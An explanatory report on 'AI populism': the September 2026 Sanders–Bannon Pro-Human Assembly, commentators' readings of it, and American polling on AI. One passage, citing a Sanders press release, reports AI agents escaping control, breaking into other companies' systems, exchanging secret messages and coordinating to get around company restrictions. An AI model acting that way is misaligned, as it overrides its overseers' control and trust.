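# "AI populism" and the left–right alliance against AI: how commentators read the Sanders–Bannon assembly of September 2026

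## The Pro-Human Assembly and the week that led to it

AI populism is politics that sets ordinary people against the companies and wealthy owners behind artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase is the title of a 2026 column by Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary. Several American writers noticed that year that people on the left and right were angry at the same companies, and that some had begun to campaign together. Much of the commentary concerns the Pro-Human Assembly, an invitation-only, one-day event in Washington on 15 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both spoke there and demanded curbs on AI. Reich and others took this as a sign that AI was changing alliances in American politics.

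### Sanders and Bannon

Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and has twice run for their presidential nomination. He calls himself a democratic socialist and has spoken for decades about the political power of the very rich. In 2025 he was telling crowds of thousands that an "oligarchy" dominated American business and politics. A year later, he sat alone in a dark room and questioned Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy and lost jobs, as The New Republic recounted in *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*. The owners of AI companies fitted easily into the argument he had been making for years.

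Bannon ran Donald Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months and worked as a White House strategist in Trump's first term. He now hosts *War Room*, a podcast popular in Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* presents him as the face of the populist right, an advocate of "economic nationalism" who thinks global corporations have too much power over American workers.

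NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the two men as the poles of American politics, which explains most of the surprise at their joint appearance. But each also disagreed with people closer to him politically. The White House wanted light regulation and an end to most state AI laws, but in May Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies wrote to the president asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sanders had rejected the view, common in both parties, that AI is a race between the United States and China. In the last week of April he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss how the two countries might cooperate on AI safety.

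People who followed AI policy had less reason to be surprised. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that at that April meeting Max Tegmark mentioned a private joke about "the Bernie to Bannon coalition", which he had watched emerge over the previous five months. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a co-founder of the organisation that convened the assembly.

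### The Future of Life Institute

That organisation is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 with some 35 staff in the United States and Europe. Its stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, and it works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, is its president and chief executive. The institute now campaigns against the power of technology billionaires, but it owes much of its size to two of them, whose gifts are among its largest. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021.

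The Future of Life Institute had begun to assemble its left–right coalition long before September. Its *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the agenda of a meeting in New Orleans, gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. In a preamble, the institute warned of a "race to replace" humans, first as creators, counsellors and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. About 90 people came. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) places the meeting in early January and reports that the organisers kept the guest list secret, so nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and MAGA broadcasters. The Institute for Family Studies endorsed the document that came out of the meeting, so it was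 not a neutral observer.

That document was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March 2026. Its 33 principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, preventing a few people or companies from gaining too much power, protecting human experience, preserving people's liberty, and holding AI companies to account. Hardin (2026) highlighted a few of the more specific principles in the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*: AI systems should never have legal personhood, companies should have to label bots as bots, and executives should face criminal liability for certain egregious harms.

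The endorsers were an unusual mix. The organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The individuals included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hardin's announcement names Bannon but not Sanders. A heading like "keeping humans in charge" can attract such a broad group more easily than a bill can, so the signatures are weak evidence of which laws these people would support together. But anyone who endorsed criminal liability for executives was accepting something AI companies would fight.

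In February the institute also launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, which by March was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. By September, this one nonprofit had been recruiting, drafting and advertising for most of a year. The crowd that came to Washington therefore shows that a left–right coalition was possible, but is weaker evidence that the two sides came together unprompted.

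### The fortnight before the assembly

The assembly took on added significance because AI companies had admitted to a series of failures of control over the summer. In a press release worded to support the senator's case for a ban, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders listed incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and broken into other companies' systems. The most striking incident involved more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the senator's office, these agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions.

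On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Superintelligence means AI that would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that this put Sanders with the "doomers", people who fear that such a system could cause a literal apocalypse, and that the dispute over their view does not follow the usual left–right divide.

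Five days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". On the same day Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether safety methods hold up, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The next day Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote of "a blind race to build a death machine first". On 10 September Leo Gao, a safety researcher with five years at OpenAI, said that the field had to slow down. The activist group Irreplaceable collected these statements, with their dates and links to the originals, on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. The dates establish the order of events, but the group chose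 the statements to alarm readers, so they are not a representative sample of opinion among AI researchers.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to slow the pace of improvements to their models. NPR reported that leaders at OpenAI had also called for a slowdown. On Monday 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a list of ways AI progress could go very badly, the first of which was that people "could lose control of the future to AI". Critics could now quote the companies' own executives, which most earlier campaigns against an industry could not do. Bannon quickly responded in a statement for Curi's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios preview of the assembly, that the "oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied about the dangers.

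President Trump responded on Sunday 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were raising the matter. He said the government could add guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same case to CNN that weekend. He said a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) would let China overtake the United States, and that emergency legislation would lose the race and threaten every American.

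The argument is that if one country stops and its rival does not, the rival gets the more powerful technology and nobody is safer. This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that also binds China, which is why Sanders was asking for a treaty with Beijing. Bannon, by contrast, wanted to deny China American chips. Johnson supported some guardrails but thought that the companies, not Congress, should police safety. That was an awkward position to hold on the weekend when leaders at two of the top companies were saying that development was moving too fast.

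Johnson's House did have a vote scheduled, for as early as the day of the assembly, on the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill was meant to shield households from higher energy costs caused by new data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. NPR described it as a nod to voters' anxiety that dealt with one part of the problem.

### What happened on 15 September

Several hundred people attended, according to a *New York Times* count cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders and Bannon gave separate speeches, and Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon took the stage after Sanders. Headlines that said they shared a stage were therefore true only in a limited sense. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that they debated, issued a joint statement or stood before the audience together.

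Sanders said that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to start work. He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and that Trump's ignorance of the subject was "truly embarrassing". He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", not a progressive or conservative issue, and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit due the following week. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted the president to act instead. He sounded much like Sanders on the companies, telling the audience that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Curi noted how far the two differed on China, and reported that the speakers generally agreed that the country needed stronger safeguards but did not agree on what those should be.

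The other speakers on the programme were as mixed a group as those at the New Orleans meeting, and included some of the same people. The members of Congress included Casar and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had recently lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was the central issue. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, was one of several union leaders, and she wanted elected officials to give safety as much weight as innovation. As an example of what could be done without Congress, she cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The religious leaders included Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also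 joined the list. Coxon was due to speak in person, a week after his warning.

Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, made a more specific demand than most, calling on Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Axios before the assembly that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Garcia and some other speakers openly hoped that the issue of AI would sway undecided voters in the November elections.

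On the same day, also from Washington, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which is separate from the assembly but closely connected to it. Its five co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, and the Future of Life Institute sits on its steering committee. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work across states and countries, design its own AI systems, test campaign messages, encourage a market for safer products and work with governments other than those of the United States and China. Its members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, policy and research bodies that are much more establishment than an assembly with Bannon on its programme.

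Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, and Sanders said he would formally introduce his bill the following week.

A different organisation, Irreplaceable, led the street protest that autumn. Founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, it launched in August and called a national walkout for 20 October to "freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. That is a small turnout for the industry's home city five weeks after the assembly, though one rally can't represent all the others. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's page include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Public Citizen, but not the Future of Life Institute. The list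 leans heavily to the left, and Bannon's side of politics did not join this protest as he had joined the September assembly.

### The commentary

Coverage of the assembly includes both news and opinion, and some of the news reports appeared before the speeches. Maham Javaid's story for NPR, which member stations such as WNYC, KCLU and KPBS also carried, was published on the morning of 15 September, so its judgement that the pairing showed AI "upending political alliances" preceded both speeches. Maria Curi previewed the assembly for Axios on 14 September and reported on it on the afternoon of the event. Two other news reports have the same date. Kathryn Watson's *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026), for CBS News, also looked ahead to the speeches, while Barrett's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026), for Scripps News,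 came out that evening. "AI populism" is an opinion column by Reich, a veteran of the Democratic left. The New Republic, a liberal magazine that had already praised Sanders's turn to AI, discussed the alliance in a newsletter. In These Times, a socialist-leaning magazine, had described left and right mixing in local campaigns before the assembly took place.

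## What "AI populism" means, and Robert Reich's argument for it

Writers who share Reich's hopes use "populism" as praise, and many of their opponents use it as an insult. Political scientists define the word more neutrally, in a way that excludes many people who want to curb AI.

### Populism in political science

The best-known definition of populism comes from *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) by Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist. Mudde says populists divide society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and think politics should carry out the people's general will. The division is moral. Populists think the elite has betrayed everyone else, which goes further than thinking that a company has made a mistake, or that workers and owners have different interests and need to bargain. Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology because it doesn't settle most policy questions, so politicians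 have to combine it with a fuller set of beliefs such as socialism or nationalism. Sanders and Bannon can therefore both be populists and still disagree about most of what a government does.

Pepper Culpepper, an Oxford political scientist, used nearly the same definition in a talk at Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, describing populism as a "moralized opposition" between the elite and the true interests of the people. He discussed *Billionaire Backlash*, his book with Taeku Lee on public anger at corporate power, in an interview for *Terms of Engagement*, from Harvard's Ash Center. Culpepper is more hopeful about populism than many of his colleagues. He thinks it can strengthen democracy if it forces elites to respond to the public and still respects the voice of citizens who disagree.

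A distinction from the American journalist John Judis's *The Populist Explosion* (2016) helps in comparing Sanders with Bannon. Judis argues that all populists set the people against an elite, but right-wing populists also accuse the elite of favouring a third group, such as immigrants or Muslims, at the people's expense. Anger at AI companies involves no third group, so on its own it fits the left-wing type. A right-wing populist who takes it up must either drop the third group or find a new one. China is an obvious candidate, and Bannon talks about it a great deal.

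e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* summarises the Argentine philosopher Ernesto Laclau's view that populists create "the people" by linking separate, unmet demands against a common enemy. This fairly describes the Pro-Human Assembly, where parents wanted safer chatbots, union leaders wanted protection for workers, and all of them could name the same few companies as opponents. Laclau's account also suggests a weakness, since the demands remain separate and a company could meet one without meeting the others.

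### What the phrase "AI populism" has meant

Reich's column made "AI populism" a headline, but the phrase was in use at least five months earlier. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the technology industry, defined it in April in *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". She had spent part of the winter among policy groups in Washington. AI populists, as she describes them, believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to lay people off and monitor them. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safer, because they object to the social change and the people directing it.

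This is close to Mudde's definition, with a self-serving elite on one side and a wronged public on the other. It also requires people to hold a worldview about AI, and *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, an essay written in reply, doubts that most people are forming a new one. On that view, people who have distrusted those in charge for decades now distrust them about AI as well. The disagreement matters in practice because safer or more widely shared AI might calm the public's anger if AI is its source, but would leave most of it in place if AI is only the latest target.

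Some writers use "AI populism" to mean a political programme rather than an attitude. In ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*, it means a political movement that does not yet exist and would win power by promising to share AI's gains. Reich's use is closer to this meaning. He called economic populism the way to "rebalance the economy to work for the many, not the few" in *Is It Time For A Populist Revolution?* (2026), an April video from Inequality Media, which he co-founded.

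If the definition of AI populism includes a remedy, it is harder to count AI populists. A *War Room* listener who loathes OpenAI but opposes higher taxes on the rich is an AI populist in Sun's sense, but perhaps not in Reich's. The looser sense, politics that sets ordinary people against the companies and owners behind AI, is better for testing claims about an alliance because it does not assume that the allies want the same thing.

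### Three hard cases

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a slowdown three days before the assembly, and so, according to the columnist Josh Hammer, did Elon Musk. Many populists want something similar, but both men belong to the elite, and neither is setting the people against it. AI populists don't regard such executives as allies either. Sun found that critics resent Amodei for publicly worrying about workers while he profits from replacing them, and that many don't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

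The companies have proposed more than a slowdown. OpenAI published a policy paper that floated higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour week and criticised the concentration of wealth in firms like itself. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests the industry may be trying to pre-empt populism by writing the new social contract before the public has decided what it wants. A populist could accept every item in such a plan and still object to the industry writing it. Support for a pause or a tax is therefore poor evidence of populism unless we know the reason for it.

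Sun counts local resistance to data centers among the signs of AI populism, but a homeowner who opposes one data center is harder to classify. The homeowner may care only about noise, water or the electricity bill, and may be content if the developer builds in the next county. That person does not see AI as an elite project and so is not a populist by Sun's definition. The same homeowner could become one during the campaign, for example after learning that officials had signed secrecy agreements with the developer. Sun explains local resistance by saying that people with no influence over AI itself use whatever leverage they have, such as attending a planning meeting. This is plausible for activists who travel to hearings outside their own area. For neighbours who stop campaigning once they win, the older explanation that they did not want a large industrial building nearby is enough.

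Some workers fear dismissal but trust the companies. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian whom Sun quotes, argues in *The Technology Trap* that people's attitudes to a technology depend on what it does to their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work, whereas the power loom replaced hand-loom weavers, who fought it. Frey's theory predicts that these workers will resist AI, but not that they will become populists, because they may blame nobody and want only retraining or a decent severance payment. Polls that measure only fear for jobs will include many such workers, and counting them all as AI populists would make the movement look much larger than it is.

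### Reich's column

Reich published the column first on his Substack newsletter. AlterNet's readers got it on 21 September 2026 from Reich (2026), in *The Trump trap*, and two days later it appeared in a Michigan newspaper as The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026). Reich begins with the assembly, where he says Sanders and Bannon demanded "a stop to AI" and its data centers. That is stronger than what the speakers agreed on, which was only that the country needed better safeguards. His argument then has four premises:

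1. The strongest force in American politics is anger at a system that people see as rigged against ordinary workers.
2. AI has become the leading example of that system, or in Reich's words "Exhibit A".
3. Until recently both parties mostly avoided criticising the wealthy corporate elites that paid for their campaigns. Republicans turned the anger on immigrants, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, "woke" leaders and others. Democrats, apart from Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a few more, turned it on Trump.
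4. This may be changing, because people can see corporations gaining while workers lose, because AI is about to widen the gap, and because Trump's administration has put greed on open display.

The practical conclusion is a challenge to Democrats. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), apparently the same column under another headline, asks whether they will embrace an economic populism fuelled by AI or give in again to big money. Headlines stated the claim more strongly than Reich did. Henderson (2026), in *US reaches 'tipping point' as 'populist fury' turns on Trump*, reported that the tipping point had already been reached, whereas Reich wrote "may be changing".

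Reich's argument depends heavily on the first premise, but he offers little evidence for it. Dislike of the other party is an obvious rival for the strongest force, and it would explain why so many voters who are angry at corporations still vote as they did before. There is also a tension with the third premise. If Republican politicians could turn anger at a rigged system on immigrants, and Democrats could turn it on Trump, then politicians have a great deal of influence over where the anger goes and could turn it away from AI companies again. Reich himself warned in *DC insider* that mass anger had already given the country Trump and could produce "Trumps, or worse".

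Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* partly supports the second premise. In its view, AI has become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make the big decisions for their own benefit. But it questions whether economic reasoning explains the feeling, since what makes logical sense often has little to do with what the public feels. Sun raises a more awkward objection, that nobody knows where AI is heading, so politicians can attach it to any policy they already wanted. Sanders, for instance, can use it to argue for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires. Reich, too, was attacking corporate power long before ChatGPT, so when he calls AI the best evidence yet, we learn more about his case than about the voters.

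The third premise has some historical support. In *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, Meyerson (2026) traced how the American right redirected populist anger. In the late nineteenth century, workers and farmers blamed "robber barons" such as Carnegie and Vanderbilt, and that anger lasted long enough to drive the New Deal of the 1930s. In the prosperous decades after the Second World War, Joseph McCarthy and then George Wallace turned it on bureaucrats and Ivy League liberals. By the late 1980s, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater described this switch, from the people who ran big business to the people who staffed big government, as a foundation of his party's success. Meyerson thinks that AI is helping to reverse the switch. His article appeared two days after the assembly in *The American Prospect*, a magazine that Reich helped to found, so his agreement with Reich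 is not quite independent.

Recent history fits Reich's claim less well, because neither party had left the big technology companies entirely alone. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, under Trump, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, under Joe Biden, when Alvaro Bedoya, the guest in Reich's April video, was one of its commissioners. The claim holds up better as one about how politicians talk. Reich made it in that form in *Class Warriors, Class Worriers, and Class Wimps*, where he complained that most Democrats worry about inequality but are reluctant to take on "the oligarchs". Donations may explain the reluctance. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, cites a colleague's view that money on the two sides cancels out, but it would not if both parties took it from the same companies.

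### How far the fall in workers' share can be blamed on AI

To support his fourth premise, Reich writes that workers' share of the economy fell from above 65 per cent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 per cent in mid-2026, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The bureau's measure covers less than "the total economy" and more than "wages", the two terms Reich uses. It is limited to the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of US output and excludes government, nonprofit organisations and farms. The bureau adds everything employers in that sector pay for labour, including health insurance and pension contributions, to an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, then divides the total by the value of the sector's output. Part of the remainder replaces worn-out machines and ageing software, and part goes in taxes on production, so investors and owners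 receive less of it than Reich suggests.

None of this makes the fall unreal. It comes to at least 12.1 percentage points:

65 − 52.9 = 12.1

About two-thirds of the fall in the labor share had happened by 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. *A new look at the declining labor share of income in the United States* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2019) put the share at about 63 per cent in 2000 and 57 per cent in 2016, by which time about 8 of the 12 points had gone. Unless the share recovered between 2016 and 2022, no more than a third of the fall can have come since ChatGPT's release. These fractions are approximate because the bureau revises its past figures.

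The pace has not obviously changed either. Workers' share fell by about 0.4 points a year both from 2000 to 2016 and from 2016 to 2026. A ten-year average could hide a sharp drop in the last year or two, when any effect of AI would be most likely to appear, but AI would be one of several possible explanations for such a drop.

Other writers on the left think the causes are much older. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work in the age of AI* accepts that AI may speed up the decline in job quality, but attributes the root cause to weaker unions and weaker enforcement of labour law, which began decades ago. Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers’ Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) likewise attributes the record low to decades of lost power at work, and calls for a stronger labour movement.

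Reich has said much the same. Futurism reports that he illustrates the problem with the gap between productivity and pay, which goes back to the 1970s. *AI and the Coming Jobless Economy* (Reich, 2026), from February, discusses a weak year for hiring. In the longer extract in Raw Story's *An economic tidal wave is heading straight for America*, he says AI "isn't the culprit directly". He blamed employers' caution about an uncertain economy, starting with Trump's tariffs.

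His September column doesn't contradict this, because its claim that AI is "on the way to" causing far more inequality is a forecast. He had explained part of that forecast in July in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (Reich, 2026), where he expected AI to destroy millions of jobs and asked who would then have the money to buy what it produced. The forecast may prove right, but an economist in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* questioned what tangible effect chatbots had had on the economy so far.

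The statistic is therefore good evidence that workers have been losing ground, and so have a reason to think the system is rigged, but weak evidence that AI is the cause. This may not matter much for Reich's political argument, since voters can be angry at AI companies because of what happened to steelworkers and call-centre staff over forty years. It matters a great deal for policy, because a complete ban on new AI models would leave at least most of the fall since 1947 in place.

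### Other explanations of the anger

Adrian Wooldridge, Bloomberg's global business columnist and a former writer at *The Economist*, is no ally of Sanders, but he partly agrees with Reich. Wooldridge (2026) argued in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* that economic revolutions cause resentment by disrupting established ways of doing things, making a few people extremely rich, and taking away other people's sense of control. The Luddites smashed more than 1,000 machines in England between 1811 and 1817, and the government sent as many as 14,000 troops against them. The weavers complained that their skills were losing value, but also that they were losing control of their own lives.

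Wooldridge thinks loss of control is the largest grievance against AI. Software rejects people's job applications, grades their work and chooses targets in war. AI's owners make matters worse by predicting terrible consequences and carrying on anyway. If he is right, Reich's remedy is incomplete, because a worker with a fair share of AI's profits could still resent taking orders from a program. Wooldridge's account also covers people who have lost no income, including parents and patients.

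Some of Wooldridge's evidence is weaker than it looks. He compares the four decades that electricity took to reach many ordinary Americans with the few months in which ChatGPT reached 100 million users. But electricity needed power stations and wires, while people could open ChatGPT's website on devices they already owned. Those users also chose to try it, so their number is weak evidence that people are losing control. He also writes that AI might displace 92 million jobs by 2030, citing the World Economic Forum. The forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* attributed those losses to several trends together, including ageing populations and the move to green energy, and projected that 170 million new jobs would more than replace them.

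His boldest prediction is that anger at AI will reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years, and may lead to terrorism. Wooldridge and Sun both cite an attack in April 2026, when someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center. The shooter left a note opposing such buildings. The same month, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Sun, he had joined an online group that wanted to pause AI, had written about the risk of human extinction, and had told readers that AI executives were "almost nothing like you". Fear of extinction and populist anger are different motives, but one person can have both. These attacks show that the danger is real, but we can infer very little from them about how many people share the attackers' views.

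Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, thinks the economic explanation misses the point. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published in the magazine *Compact* in July, Conti (2026) reads Americans' mistrust of AI as a sign that they still love liberty. He thinks their various complaints reflect a half-formed intuition that a free society cannot survive widespread use of AI. He contrasts the United States with China, where people are more favourable to AI and have not been free for some time.

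Conti thinks the deeper harm is to humanity's place in the world. Until recently only human beings used language, and now machines talk, write and imitate personalities. Taxing the companies or nationalising them would not change this, because a nationalised chatbot would still imitate a person. He wants to limit the spread of such systems through society and end the pursuit of superintelligence. He objects to the technology more than to its owners, so his position is not really populist. It explains why the archbishop and the actors were at the assembly better than Reich's does, and it matches the declaration's principles about protecting the human experience.

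But an intuition people can't express is very hard to test. Conti can count complaints about electricity bills and jobs alike as evidence of a love of liberty, which leaves nothing that would count against his view. The contrast with China also has simpler explanations, including decades of fast growth that people associate with new technology, and a government that restricts criticism. And if human distinctiveness were the main worry, one would expect the fiercest campaigns to be against chatbots, but many are against data centers. Conti could answer, as Sun does, that people fight where they have leverage, but then we could no longer infer from the campaigns which worry lies behind them.

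Hammer, a conservative, rejects the anger itself. His Patriot Post article *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), written three days after the assembly, likens fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and the Covid-19 lockdowns. He thinks politicians in both parties are using AI as a convenient scapegoat before an election. He says the AI companies' leaders helped them by announcing that their product might take people's jobs and end humanity. Hammer praises Trump for calling the panic a "hoax". He quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, who held that a representative owes voters his judgement and should not simply obey their opinions. He does accept some worries, such as a chatbot telling a troubled teenager how to harm herself.

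Hammer is right that popularity doesn't make a fear reasonable, and that a politician who only repeats what voters already believe is not much use to them. But "moral panic", a term the sociologist Stanley Cohen made famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), means a reaction out of proportion to the threat. Hammer would therefore have to show that the threat from AI is small, and comparisons with Salem can't do that. The accused at Salem gave detailed confessions of witchcraft, but these were false and made under pressure. Some of the most alarming statements about AI come from people who run or recently left the leading laboratories, and who faced no such pressure. Hammer suspects Musk of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain why researchers resign.

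He also argues that opinion changed too fast to be reasonable. His evidence is a pair of polls taken nine months apart, but the earlier one was about data centers and the later one was about whether AI could destroy humanity, so comparing them can't show that people changed their minds. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, gives a better account of where the distrust came from in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He says many Americans doubt that they will be among AI's winners because of their experience with technology over the last 20 years. They may be wrong to expect the same from AI, but they are reasoning from their own experience, not panicking.

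## How many Americans oppose AI, and how much they care

Sanders wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans "don't trust the AI oligarchs". His article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cited a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, 70 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs, 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, and 65 per cent opposed a new data center in their community. Only 5 per cent thought that the people leading AI's development represented their interests.

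He copied the figures correctly from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. But the figures measure separate opinions. Someone can enjoy using ChatGPT and still oppose a data center near their home, or think AI is harmful and want no new law. The evidence of opposition is strong on most of these questions but weaker on opinions of the companies, which matter most to AI populism.

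### Harm

Quinnipiac asked whether, in "your day-to-day life", AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good". Sanders left out the words about daily life, which matter because the same respondents answered differently about other subjects. On health care, they split almost evenly, with 45 per cent expecting more harm and 43 per cent more good. On education, 64 per cent expected more harm and 27 per cent more good. The share expecting more harm in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent eleven months later.

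Roser (2026) compared five national surveys to see how much such results depend on the question. His article, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, appeared in Our World in Data, a research publication at Oxford. He used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out online panels that anyone can join, which can give very different results. One such panel found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, it got 3 per cent.

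From 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. More were concerned than excited (52 per cent) than the reverse (9 per cent), while 37 per cent chose the middle answer, that they felt both equally. Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer when they surveyed 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and only 9 per cent gave the positive answer.

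A majority of Americans say AI does more harm than good when pollsters make them choose a side, but not when Gallup offers a middle answer. But the middle answer draws more people away from the optimistic side than from the pessimistic one. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's poll and by nearly 6 to 1 in Pew's, although Pew asked about feelings rather than effects. In all five of Roser's surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive.

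### Speed

The best recent poll on the pace of AI is from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei and Altman issued their warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow", with "about right" as the third option.

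The figure was already high before those warnings. In a Fox News poll of voters in late January, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 59 per cent said "too quickly". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the week of the assembly that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not halt it. That position is closer to what Amodei was asking for than to a ban on superintelligence, though a temporary pause falls somewhere between the two.

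### Regulation

When Quinnipiac asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", 74 per cent said it was not. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports another random-sample survey, of 1,330 adults in February and March, in which 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But there is very little regulation at present, so people who want more don't necessarily want a lot. In an Ipsos poll that FiftyPlusOne also cites, only 50 per cent thought the government should have a major role in overseeing AI, and 41 per cent preferred a minor one.

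Support is higher for vaguer proposals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, put support for independent safety standards for AI companies at 86 per cent. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that over 90 per cent of respondents thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails. With agreement that broad, and with Trump himself saying in September that the government could add guardrails, the question can't distinguish his supporters from Sanders's.

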